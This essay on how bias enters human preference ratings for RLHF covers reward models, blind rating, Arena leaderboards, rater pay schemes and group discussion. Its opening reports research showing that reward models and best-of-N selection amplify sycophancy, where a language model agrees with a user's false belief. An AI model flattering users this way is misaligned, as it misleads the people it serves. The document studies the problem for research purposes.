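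In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied this process for sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They took many prompts containing a false belief, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

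Under best-of-N selection, as N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward model favoured it and less common on the others. Raters who prefer answers that agree with the user could cause the reward model's bias towards agreement, but the experiment doesn't prove that they did. A reward model might also score the false answers highly because it can't detect that they are false.

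A trained model can also favour a feature more than people do. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), preference models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of tests that isolated features such as length. The paper traces these biases to the training data and reports that adding examples that penalise the unwanted feature reduced them.

### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

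If developers can tell which comparisons are biased, they can give those comparisons less weight in training. Horter and colleagues apply this idea by adjusting the rationality parameter β separately for each comparison.

First, an AI judge estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. Then a formula converts this estimate into a weight between 0 and 1:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

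θ is the estimated chance of bias at which a comparison gets half weight, and k controls how sharply the weight falls around that point. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. With these values, a comparison with an estimated 30% chance of bias gets a weight of 0.95, and one with a 50% chance gets 0.05.

The training algorithm multiplies the reward gap by this weight before it calculates the penalty for a wrong prediction. If the reward model scores the rater's choice two points below the other answer, a weight of 0.95 pulls the scores towards that choice about thirty times as hard as a weight of 0.05. The developers then use the reward model to train a language model as usual.

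The judge looks at the answer the rater chose as well as the question. A tricky question may mislead most raters, but labels from those who still choose the right answer are especially useful. When Horter and colleagues based the weight on the question alone, the benefit disappeared.

The method was tested on questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, each with one correct answer and one that fits the bias. The labels were simulated, and three out of four favoured the biased answer. On the larger dataset, with 2,900 test questions, an untrained model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Standard training on the biased labels reduced this to 1.8%, while training with adjusted weights raised it to 67.6%. Lowering β equally for every comparison didn't help, because it doesn't change which answer the labels favour.

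This is a large improvement, but much of it probably comes from the judge. Every question appeared with labels for both answers, and the weights were nearly all or nothing. The method therefore mostly kept the labels the judge agreed with and ignored the rest, which is close to letting the judge choose the answers.

### What if the bias estimate is wrong?

If the judge mistakes the correct answer for the biased one, the method keeps the bad labels and discards the good one. Horter and colleagues examined this risk by adding random noise to the judge's estimates. As the judge's accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, the average helpful change in weights went from 1.84 to 1.12 times the average harmful change. They calculated only the weights and didn't retrain the models. Random noise is also an easier case than a judge that always makes the same mistake, which would add a new shared error.

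The results for separate biases depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the trained model's accuracy was over 80 points higher than with standard training. Where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was one point at most. Horter and colleagues find it reassuring that poor judging didn't make things worse, but standard training had already left accuracy near zero, so it could hardly have fallen further.

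On this dataset, the researchers also used 20 examples with known answers for each type of bias to check whether the judge's estimates pointed the wrong way, and reversed the estimates if they did.

Anchoring poses a further problem because a judge can't detect from an answer that a rater chose it after reading a terrible one or seeing a colleague's vote. It may only recognise a bias that shows in the answer's content, such as a mistake about probability. To reweight for these hidden influences, a developer would have to record what was on the rater's screen.

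Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, go further and let the algorithm reverse a label. Their method uses features such as answer length to estimate the probability that each comparison's label was flipped. If the estimate is above 50%, training treats the rejected answer as the preferred one. To test it, they flipped 40% of the labels in a public dataset according to such features and trained a small model. Standard DPO then ranked 52% of clean test pairs correctly, and the new method ranked 71%. Two methods that assume a uniform rate of random error ranked 54% and 48%.

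But the simulated flips followed the same kind of formula that the method fits, which makes them easier to find than real errors. The length features also don't record which answer is longer, so they can identify pairs that raters are likely to get wrong, but not a general lean towards long answers.

### What the labels can't reveal

Ferrara and colleagues prove that ratings alone can't separate a shared bias from real quality. Suppose all raters favour answers with bullet points. Bullet points might make an answer one point better, or they might add nothing and every rater might overvalue them by one point. Both explanations predict the same choices, so no amount of data from these raters can show which is correct.

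Their method can measure how raters differ, but the developer has to decide how much of the shared preference counts as bias. They normally set the algorithm to keep a chosen feature about as common as it was before training. This removed 81–95% of the shift towards the favoured signatures and about half of the increase in length. A method that gives more weight to groups of raters whose preferences the model fits badly removed only 4–18% of the shift in signatures, because the groups mostly shared the bias.

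*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for simulated users who learn by trial and error. A user with a fixed bias can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a different environment, so someone who sees only the choices can't tell the two users apart.

Developers therefore need some labels that the influence hasn't touched. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, use a small set of trusted human labels to correct a large set of biased labels from an AI. The method builds on a simple calculation:

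corrected rate = AI's rate on all pairs + (human rate − AI's rate on the trusted pairs)

Suppose an AI prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. On 500 pairs that trusted people also judged, the AI prefers the longer answer 71% of the time and the people prefer it 58% of the time. The AI's rate is 13 points higher than the people's, so the corrected rate is 70 − 13 = 57%. Adding more AI labels hardly improves this estimate, because its precision depends mainly on the 500 human labels. Frankel and colleagues therefore let the algorithm accept a little of the AI's bias when that makes the overall error smaller.

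The same approach could correct human labels swayed by a suggestion, with blind ratings as the trusted set. In the example with answers A and B, comparison with the blind ratings would show that the suggestion had lowered A's log-odds by 0.61. A developer could add 0.61 back to the first answer's log-odds on other pairs where the suggestion favoured the second answer, provided the suggestion had swayed raters about equally on all of them.

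## Blind independent rating: the procedure and the errors it leaves

Blind independent rating hides other people's scores, suggested labels and the name of the system that wrote each answer. It costs more than ordinary rating, mainly because several people judge the same item. Public leaderboards and some expert evaluations already use parts of it. It can't remove errors that raters bring with them, such as a shared taste for long answers, and some ways of paying raters make those errors worse.

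### The procedure in order

Suppose a developer has two models' answers to 1,000 prompts and wants to know which model is better. The developer first removes the models' names from the answers and any file names. This stops raters from favouring a company they like or marking down a version with a bad reputation. Removing the names takes little effort, but raters who don't know that a system tends to invent sources have less reason to check its sources.

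The software then randomises the order of the items, and which response appears on the left, separately for each rater. This takes almost no effort and keeps order effects from adding up in favour of one model.

Giving each pair to several raters is the expensive step, since 1,000 pairs need 3,000 judgements with three raters each. Averaging their judgements reduces the effect of individual mistakes. A developer collecting training data may prefer to spend the money on more prompts, because a reward model already pools labels from many pairs. As a compromise, the developer can use three raters for a random tenth of the pairs and one rater for the rest. For 10,000 pairs, this takes 12,000 judgements and still lets the developer measure how much raters disagree.

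Raters see no scores, vote counts or suggested labels while they work. This prevents herding and anchoring on a machine's label, but it also withholds correct guidance. Raters can still get a machine's opinion by asking a chatbot. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a paper on a public dataset of human comparisons, reports that the two companies supplying the raters took several measures to stop them from using language models.

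The software locks each score before it reveals which model wrote the answer or what other raters thought. If raters then change their minds, the software stores the revised score separately. Raters need a chance to correct slips before the lock, or the locked scores will include them.

Some items then appear a second time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart and preferably in another session. They estimate that each rater needs 15–20 repeats for a reliable consistency score. At 50 cents per judgement, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeats expose careless or undecided raters but not fixed biases. A rater who always picks the longer answer still scores as consistent, as does one who reads "helpful" as "comforting" when the developer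 meant "informative".

Finally, the developer combines the scores but keeps the individual ratings. Five scores of 4 have the same average as 1, 1, 4, 7 and 7, but only the second set shows a split. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) studied such splits by asking 100 people to rate the same 150 requests to an AI for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. Features of the requests explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' backgrounds and values explained about 2% on their own and 7% in combination with one another. Much of the spread therefore remains unexplained and could be individual judgement or noise. A developer who keeps the spread still has to decide how to treat a split, because a standard reward model gives each answer a single score.

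### What laboratories and leaderboards have disclosed

The early RLHF papers followed only part of this procedure. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers shared a chat room in 2020, and most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT in 2022 had only one label each.

OpenAI's more recent test of professional work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), comes closer. It tested seven models on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and explained their rankings in writing. Each model did every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt against a human professional's work. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time.

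That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, and each took over an hour on average. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of methods for judging legal work, reports that recruited annotators typically earned $100 to $150 an hour. At those rates, grading one model would cost at least $200,000 to $300,000 if experts spent a separate hour on each comparison. That expense gives developers a reason to look for something cheaper. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) repeats the test with an AI judge, hiding each author's identity and balancing the positions. Three AI judges agreed with one another 72–77% of the time, but models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

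Arena, a public site for comparing AI models, uses a much cheaper kind of blind rating. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. Arena's *FAQ* says that the names appear immediately after the vote and that only anonymous votes count towards the rankings. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) describes an exception for video, where the names appeared after two votes on the same pair. The site counted only the votes cast before the names appeared.

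The video rankings were also the first on the site to allow several votes on one pair of outputs. In the text rankings, each pair of answers got one vote, from the person who wrote the prompt. One vote per pair works for ranking models over many thousands of votes, but it can't show whether two people would agree about the same answers.

Arena's voters can break the blinding by asking a model its name. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that researchers identified 64 unreleased models from 10 companies by asking "Who are you?" Arena discards votes from conversations in which a user tries to identify a model. In July 2025, these made up less than 4% of all votes. Arena also removes voters with "statistically anomalous" patterns, but the changelog doesn't define that term, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter ever removes sincere voters with unusual tastes.

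Blind voting doesn't protect a ranking from selective publication. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may test several unreleased versions of a model under code names and receive the results privately. If a company tests ten equally good versions, each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the company publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 8 points too high on average. Arena reduces this problem by marking the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its public release.

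Much less is public about the ratings that train leading models. GDPval, for example, covers only testing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that available preference datasets usually lack records of raters' workload, breaks and earlier assignments, and don't always identify who gave each rating. They add that nobody has directly measured the correlation between RLHF raters. Without that figure, a developer can't calculate the effective number of raters.

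It isn't safe to fill these gaps by assuming that all developers work alike. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that existing pipelines handle the choice of raters, the instructions, and the checking and combining of labels in "strikingly different ways". In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries were told to follow their own opinion, whereas many other projects give raters criteria. Disagreement is natural when raters follow their own opinion, but it may be a sign of error when they apply given criteria.

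### Agreement can fall while the data improve

Developers often report the percentage of items on which raters agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure from the social sciences, corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than randomly shuffling the labels among the items would produce. With two options that raters choose equally often, chance disagreement is 50%. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed 27% of the time, which gives an alpha of about 0.46.

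The correction for chance agreement matters more when one label is common. If raters call 90% of answers safe, shuffled labels would agree 82% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% gives an alpha of only 0.44. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. For numerical scores it normally uses squared distances, so a 1 and a 7 count as a much larger disagreement than a 6 and a 7.

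But alpha rises when raters copy each other as well as when they judge well. In the earlier example of a second rater who reviews the first one's labels, alpha would be 0.16 if both worked blind and 0.58 if the second saw the first one's label. A developer who chose the procedure with the higher alpha would record fewer disagreements but gain no accuracy.

A low alpha can also go with a dependable average. For n raters who score on a scale and whose errors are independent, the share of the variation in average scores that reflects real differences between items is roughly

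reliability of the average = nα / (1 + (n − 1)α)

With an alpha of 0.3, the average of ten raters has a reliability of 0.81. If copying raises alpha to 0.6, the formula gives 0.94, but that figure is misleading because the formula treats everything the raters have in common, including what they copied, as true quality.

Low agreement among raters isn't a good sign in itself, since vague instructions and careless work also cause it. A developer can compare two procedures fairly by testing both on items with known answers.

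### Length, style and recognisable systems

Hiding names and votes doesn't help when most raters take length or a confident tone as a sign of quality, because the cue is in the answer itself.

Arena's votes show how much this can matter. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry model. With length alone, their formula amounts to this:

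P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + γz)))

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Here γ measures how strongly length affects votes. Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional, so a 40-token answer gets a z of 0.33 against a 20-token one, while 520 tokens against 500 gives only 0.02. The full version also counted headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

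Correcting for style can go too far. A step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better, and a formula fitted to existing votes can't separate the two effects. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials. Style also affects votes differently depending on the task, which is why Arena went back to the ordinary formula for its search rankings in August 2025. Arena has also tried correcting for emojis and emotional tone.

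*compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public comparison site, adds that an answer's opening words may carry too much weight and that slow responses may put voters off. The paper argues that many such effects are hard to remove while collecting votes because they come from ordinary human judgement rather than labelling mistakes.

Style can also reveal which model produced the work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names but left the work unchanged, and they warn that experts may still have recognised some models' work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

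Even if graders only occasionally recognise which system wrote an answer, this could affect a close result. Suppose two systems are equally good, 30% of graders recognise one of them, and this raises their chance of choosing it from 50% to 60%. That system will win 53% of comparisons. With 1,980 independent comparisons, the standard error is 1.1 points, so the lead would look statistically significant. Rewriting every answer in one neutral style would hide the author but also change the work being judged. A less intrusive check is to ask graders, after they have locked their scores, to guess who wrote each answer. If they guess better than chance, the developer can check whether those who guessed correctly scored differently.

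### A standard that moves

Blind raters can become stricter together. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie or say that both were bad.

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share went from 15.5% to 23.3% and rose in every pair. The same voters grew harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. Yet in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner didn't change.

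Chen and colleagues think that people reject both answers when the better one falls below a threshold, and that using better AI raises this threshold. Choosing the better of two answers doesn't require a threshold. They found no sign that voters became harsher immediately after seeing a strong model, so the threshold seems to rise slowly rather than through the item-to-item contrast found in some labelling tasks.

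Harder questions may explain part of the rise, because Arena's voters write their own prompts. The increase remained after adjustment for language, topic and difficulty tags, but the data contained no prompt text, so these controls could only be approximate. Chen and colleagues also identified voters by network address, which several people may share.

The result suggests that developers can pool preference comparisons from different months more safely than verdicts on whether an answer is acceptable. To correct those verdicts for shifts in raters' standards, developers can keep showing raters some of the same old answers. If the rejection rate for the old answers rises from 16% to 22%, a new set with a 20% rejection rate would have had a rate of about 14% under the earlier standard. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to estimate each month's shift, the average upward trend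 fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

### Paying raters to agree

A developer can easily check for careless raters by comparing each rater with the majority. But if pay or continued work depends on matching the majority, raters have a reason to guess what others will say.

Suppose answer A is long and confident but contains a false date, while B is short and correct. A careful rater notices the mistake but expects only 30% of other raters to notice it and choose B. If the rater earns a $1 bonus for matching one randomly chosen colleague, choosing B earns 30 cents on average and choosing A earns 70 cents. If the bonus depends on matching the majority of five colleagues, B earns 16 cents and A earns 84 cents. Blind rating doesn't remove the incentive to choose A, because the rater can predict the other votes without seeing them.

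Peer prediction is meant to reward honest answers when nobody knows the truth. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005. Their method uses one rater's report to predict another's and pays according to how accurate the prediction is, but it requires knowing how the raters' judgements are related. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a version that needs only the labels. Two raters earn a bonus if they agree on a pair of answers they both judged, and lose the same amount if their labels on two unrelated pairs match. The penalty offsets the reward for agreement that has nothing to do with the answers.

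In the table below, the bonus is $1, each answer is equally likely to be longer, and honest raters agree 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's labellers did.

| What both raters do | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement on unrelated pairs | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click at random | 50% | 50% | $0.00 |
| Judge honestly | 73% | 50% | $0.23 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | $0.50 |

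Under this scheme, raters earn more for honest work than for random clicking, but they earn even more for using a shared shortcut. If the shortcut is always choosing the longer answer, a developer could remove the reward by recording each choice as "longer" or "shorter". Raters who used it would then match on unrelated pairs too and earn nothing. But the developer would have to anticipate every such shortcut.

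Peer prediction doesn't help the rater who spotted the false date either. On average, the rater would lose 20 cents by choosing B and earn 20 cents by choosing A. The scheme rewards honesty only when raters take their own opinion as a sign of what others think, and this rater knows that most others will miss the mistake.

Developers can instead score raters on items with known answers, often called golden questions. In an experiment in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), each person judged nine comparisons, two of which were golden. The researchers chose the two on which a reward model's confidence was highest, with an estimated probability above 99.99%. Such obvious items can catch inattentive raters, though someone clicking at random would get both right a quarter of the time. They won't identify raters who miss subtle mistakes. To find those raters,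 the developer could ask experts to put a checkable error into the longer, more confident answer, then pay raters who notice it.

### When there may be no preference to measure

Averaging relies on each rater having an opinion about the item, even if they report it imperfectly. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often don't have one, especially on questions about values. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no settled view, and that their answers can change when someone asks again.

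In PRISM, a public set of ratings of AI conversations, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person rated identical answers from the same model at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had made up a preference on the spot in 14.

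The researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases show that unstable ratings exist but not how common they are. The paper also reports that 136 of 683 pairs of very similar items (20%) received different scores. But only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical answers, so some of the others may have deserved different scores.

According to the paper's abstract, removing the most inconsistent raters from the harm ratings in PluriHarms changes the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. The appendix describes a simulation in which panels of five rated each request and a score of 50 separated harmful from harmless. Keeping only the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 verdicts, and keeping only the less consistent half changed 11.

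If the simulation covered all 150 requests, removing the inconsistent raters changed 11.3% of verdicts and removing the consistent raters changed 7.3%. The published figure for removing the inconsistent raters is 18.6%, which may combine both sets of changes, since they total 28, or 18.7%. The changes after removing consistent raters suggest that some verdicts change simply because the panel is different. Such changes are especially likely in PluriHarms because it deliberately includes many borderline requests.

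The meaning of "inconsistent" is another problem. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme:

inconsistency = variance within the theme / variance expected for random requests

The expected variance was calculated from the same person's other ratings. A high ratio of observed to expected variance may mean that someone rates erratically, or that they distinguish carefully between mild and serious requests on the same theme, which PluriHarms was designed to include. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, but this doesn't show that the higher ratings were more accurate.

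A more direct test compared requests with nearly the same meaning. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request about suppressing the reactor's automatic shutdown. Across three such pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. This is better evidence that wording affects judgement, but there were only three pairs, and one researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

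All the PluriHarms ratings measure how harmful requests are, not which of two AI answers is better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that nobody has yet shown that filtering raters this way improves a reward model. For now, the evidence supports repeating items and offering a "no preference" option more strongly than it supports discarding people whose ratings vary.

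### Could working conditions bias raters?

Raters may also share a state of mind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stressful work may lead raters to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and delay practical advice. Hiding names and scores would not reduce this effect, and raters on the same schedule might all shift toward such answers.

The paper offers no direct evidence that this has happened to preference raters. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, where workers repeatedly view violent or abusive material. The same companies may employ both groups, but public sources don't show how often people move between the two jobs.

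The paper proposes an audit of finished models using 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Researchers would collect at least five answers to each prompt and measure, for example, how early the model validates the user's feelings and how often it turns to practical help. If the hypothesis is right, the comforting style should be strongest on distressing prompts and largely absent on neutral ones.

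But a company may have trained its model to respond warmly to distressed users, which would produce the same pattern. The planned pilot can't settle this either. It would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model whose new preference comparisons were rated by GPT-4o rather than by people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the pilot would test only whether their measurements work.

They also suggest looking for changes in raters' choices over time, but such changes can have other causes. Arena's voters became harsher though they shared no employer or work schedule. A better test would have the same people judge similar blind comparisons under neutral and stressful conditions, in random order. The paper proposes controlled studies of this kind and notes that they would need ethical review. A company whose raters already handle distressing material could start by having them judge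 the same few neutral comparisons before and after those assignments.

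## Group discussion, groupthink and the case for scoring first

Blind raters can't correct each other. If one notices a false date in an answer, the others never hear about it. Discussion would let them share what they noticed, but it would also bring back the influences that blind rating keeps out. A sensible compromise is to have every rater record a score before anyone talks. Experiments on difficult labelling tasks show that talking afterwards can make people much more accurate when a question has a correct answer. But in studies of expert reviewers, discussion made the experts agree more without making their verdicts much more dependable. This evidence comes from committees, peer review and crowdsourcing, so it applies to preference data for AI only by analogy.

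### Janis's theory of groupthink

The best-known warning about group discussion comes from the psychologist Irving Janis, who popularised the word "groupthink" in the early 1970s to describe premature agreement in which group members suppress doubts and alternatives. As Esser recounts in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998), Janis built the theory from four American decisions that ended badly: neglecting the defence of Pearl Harbor in 1941, sending troops into North Korea in 1950, invading Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and escalating the Vietnam War. He contrasted them with two decisions he thought were made well, the Marshall Plan and the response to the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up, which he considered his best example of groupthink.

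*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out Janis's theory of groupthink as a chain of causes. It starts with a close-knit group, which Janis thought was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Groupthink becomes more likely if the group has little contact with outsiders, its leader pushes a favourite option, it has no methodical way of reaching decisions, or its members have similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress also makes it more likely, especially when members see little hope of finding anything better than the leader's plan.

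Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, take the group's morality for granted, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, believe that everyone agrees and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. A group with these symptoms considers few options, ignores the risks of its choice, makes little use of experts and prepares no backup plan.

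Later studies of historical cases support parts of this chain. Janis and two colleagues scored 19 international crises and found that American decisions with more of these defects had worse outcomes. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues analysed ten decisions and agreed with how Janis had classified the original seven. But they found that poor organisation and procedures predicted groupthink, while close-knit groups and stressful situations did not.

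Janis's historical cases can't show that groupthink causes bad decisions, because he started with failures and looked for what they had in common. Successful groups may have the same features. Aldag and Fuller also point out that people who know a decision failed tend to assume the group made it badly.

Laboratory experiments avoid that problem, though their subjects were students making hypothetical decisions. Esser reviewed 11 of them and found little sign that close-knit groups were more prone to groupthink. In some experiments, members of close-knit groups held back fewer doubts. The evidence on leaders was more consistent. Groups whose leaders pushed a view usually mentioned fewer facts and considered fewer options. In a 1985 experiment, groups tended to accept a solution their leader had proposed early, even though members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups agreed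 with theirs.

Aldag and Fuller warn that the finding about leaders is partly true by definition, since a leader who discourages alternatives will hear fewer of them. They also note that no study had tested the whole theory or produced results entirely in its favour. Little had changed by 2011, when Rose wrote in the review *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables.

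A developer can take some precautions without accepting the whole theory of groupthink. For example, a team lead can speak last. The team also shouldn't have to reach a unanimous verdict. In a 1993 experiment that Esser describes, groups that had to agree unanimously made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority.

### Shared facts, extreme positions and first proposals

Ordinary discussion can go wrong without any of Janis's symptoms, partly because people mostly discuss what they all already know. If three raters compare answers A and B, they might all notice the same two mistakes in A, while each notices a different mistake in B. Each rater then prefers B, having seen only one mistake in it. But together they have found three mistakes in B, so A is better if all the mistakes are equally serious.

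Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because the better option becomes visible only when people combine what they know. Discussion doesn't reliably reveal the better option. If each rater has a 40% chance of mentioning each mistake they noticed, each of A's mistakes has a 78% chance of coming up, because three people could mention it. Each of B's mistakes has a 40% chance, and the chance that all three come up is 6%.

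Researchers have run dozens of experiments in which they give some facts to everyone in a group and others to only one member. The groups tend to dwell on the shared facts and often choose the worse option. In a 2003 experiment by Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek, people were more likely to switch to the better option when the group didn't repeat the shared facts. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch argue in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (2012) that groups can do better than any of their members would alone, but that this depends on how intensively and impartially they discuss and weigh the information.

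Scoring first doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because people who already have a favourite can be slow to accept facts against it. A better precaution is to have raters write down the mistakes they noticed along with their scores, then show everyone the combined list. Developers also shouldn't limit discussion to items on which raters disagree. In the example, all three raters chose B, so under that limit they wouldn't have discussed the comparison.

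Group polarisation is another problem: after talking, a group often takes a more extreme position in the direction it already favoured. Five raters who give an answer 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6 out of 7 might settle on 6 after discussion, although their average was 5.4. One explanation is that most of the arguments they hear support the view most of them already hold. Discussion could therefore strengthen a slight preference for long answers if raters share one.

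The first proposal may also have too much influence. In a 1987 experiment by McGuire, Kiesler and Siegel, the first solution proposed predicted the group's decision better than the members' combined opinions before the discussion. But the first speakers had volunteered, so they may have been more assertive people who would have won the argument whenever they spoke. Suzanne Weisband tested this in 1992 by choosing some of the first speakers at random, and they had much less influence than those who volunteered. However, the groups knew the choice was random, which may have made them take those speakers less seriously.

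### Score, share, discuss, score again

In delayed discussion, each rater first scores the answers alone and writes a short reason, such as "B gets the date wrong". The software locks these scores, then shows everyone's scores and reasons without names. The raters discuss what they missed or understood differently. Each rater then scores the answers again in private, and the developer keeps both sets of scores.

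The last step lets people who gave in during discussion record what they actually think, but it doesn't help when a bad argument has convinced them. A 1989 analysis of six of the groupthink decisions found that members went along without being convinced in two cases, including the Bay of Pigs, and came to believe in the decision in the other four.

Researchers developed several versions of this procedure long before anyone used it to label data:

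| Method | Before the exchange | How people exchange views | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi method | Each person gives a private estimate, usually with reasons | They read anonymous estimates and reasons, without meeting | They revise privately, often over several rounds |
| Nominal group technique | Each person writes down ideas in silence | They present the ideas in turn, then discuss them to make them clear | They rank or vote privately |
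| Estimate–talk–estimate | Each person gives a private estimate | They talk freely | They give a second private estimate |

The Delphi method suits raters who work at different times and hides who holds which opinion, but it makes it harder to question someone's reasoning. The nominal group technique gives quiet members a turn and brings out points that only one person noticed, though it works better for collecting ideas than for scoring thousands of answers. Estimate–talk–estimate allows real argument, but confident speakers can dominate it.

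Some evidence supports Delphi. *Improving deliberation*, a chapter of teaching notes on group decisions, cites a 2001 review by Rowe and Wright in which Delphi groups did better in 12 of 14 studies than statistical groups, which simply combine separate judgements. But the improvement can be small. In an experiment described in the same chapter, groups of five students forecast a campus shop's sales. Compared with the average of the members' first estimates, the Delphi method reduced the error by 2.3% and open discussion by 0.8%.

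The best method was to have the group choose its best member and use that person's estimate, which reduced error by 7.5%. But after the discussion, the chosen members moved their estimates towards the group's average, which made their errors 8.5% larger than those of their first estimates. The experiment had only four groups, so the differences between methods could easily be due to chance.

### Does the first speaker sway the group?

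Machine learning conferences already use a form of delayed discussion. Reviewers score a paper separately, read the other reviews and the authors' reply, and then discuss the paper online. At ICML 2020, one of the field's largest conferences, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues tested whether the first person to speak has too much influence on the decision (*A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, 2023).

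The organisers chose 1,544 papers that seemed close to the borderline and on which reviewers disagreed. The 2,797 reviewers who took part in the discussions did not know about the experiment. For 755 papers, chosen at random, the organisers emailed the reviewer with the highest initial score to ask them to start the discussion, and later asked the reviewer with the lowest score to contribute. For the other 789 papers, they asked the most negative reviewer to start and the most positive one to contribute later. The second request was meant to ensure that the same kinds of people took part in both groups and only the order differed.

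Many reviewers did as the organisers asked. In the first group, the most positive reviewer spoke first in 53% of discussions and the most negative in 15%. In the second group, the figures were 9% and 59%. Participation was about equally common in both groups, and a typical discussion had three participants and four messages.

| | Positive reviewer asked to start | Negative reviewer asked to start |
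|---|---|---|
| First speaker's average initial score (1–6) | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Change in first speaker's score | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Change in all reviewers' average score | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Change in the spread of scores | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

The conference accepted slightly fewer papers in the first group, but it would have accepted more if reviewers had followed the first speaker. The difference could be chance (p = 0.12 in the 2020 version of the paper by Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, and p = 0.10 in the published version, which used a different test). The scores within each paper moved closer together, but the average score across papers hardly changed. That doesn't rule out polarisation, because rises for some papers could have cancelled out falls for others.

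The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 points fewer acceptances to 1 point more. Since the emails changed who spoke first for only about 44% of papers, a 1-point effect overall would mean a 2- or 3-point effect for those papers. So speaking first probably doesn't give a reviewer's side a large advantage, at least when that reviewer is the most positive or most negative.

The earlier scores may be the reason, because reviewers who had already written down an opinion had less need to adopt someone else's. This would fit research described by Frey and van de Rijt, in which seeing other votes helped groups whose members had first voted alone. But the trial can't prove it, because every paper's reviewers scored before they talked. To test it, the organisers would have needed another group of papers whose reviewers started talking without having scored.

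Other explanations are possible. Reviewers could read each other's reviews before the discussion, so they may have learned little from the first message. They also didn't know each other's names, which reduces social pressure. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that reviewing is an analytical task and may leave less room for mental shortcuts than the simpler problems in earlier experiments. Senior organisers made the final decision, and they could see the original reviews as well as the discussion.

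### Agreement within the group and outside it

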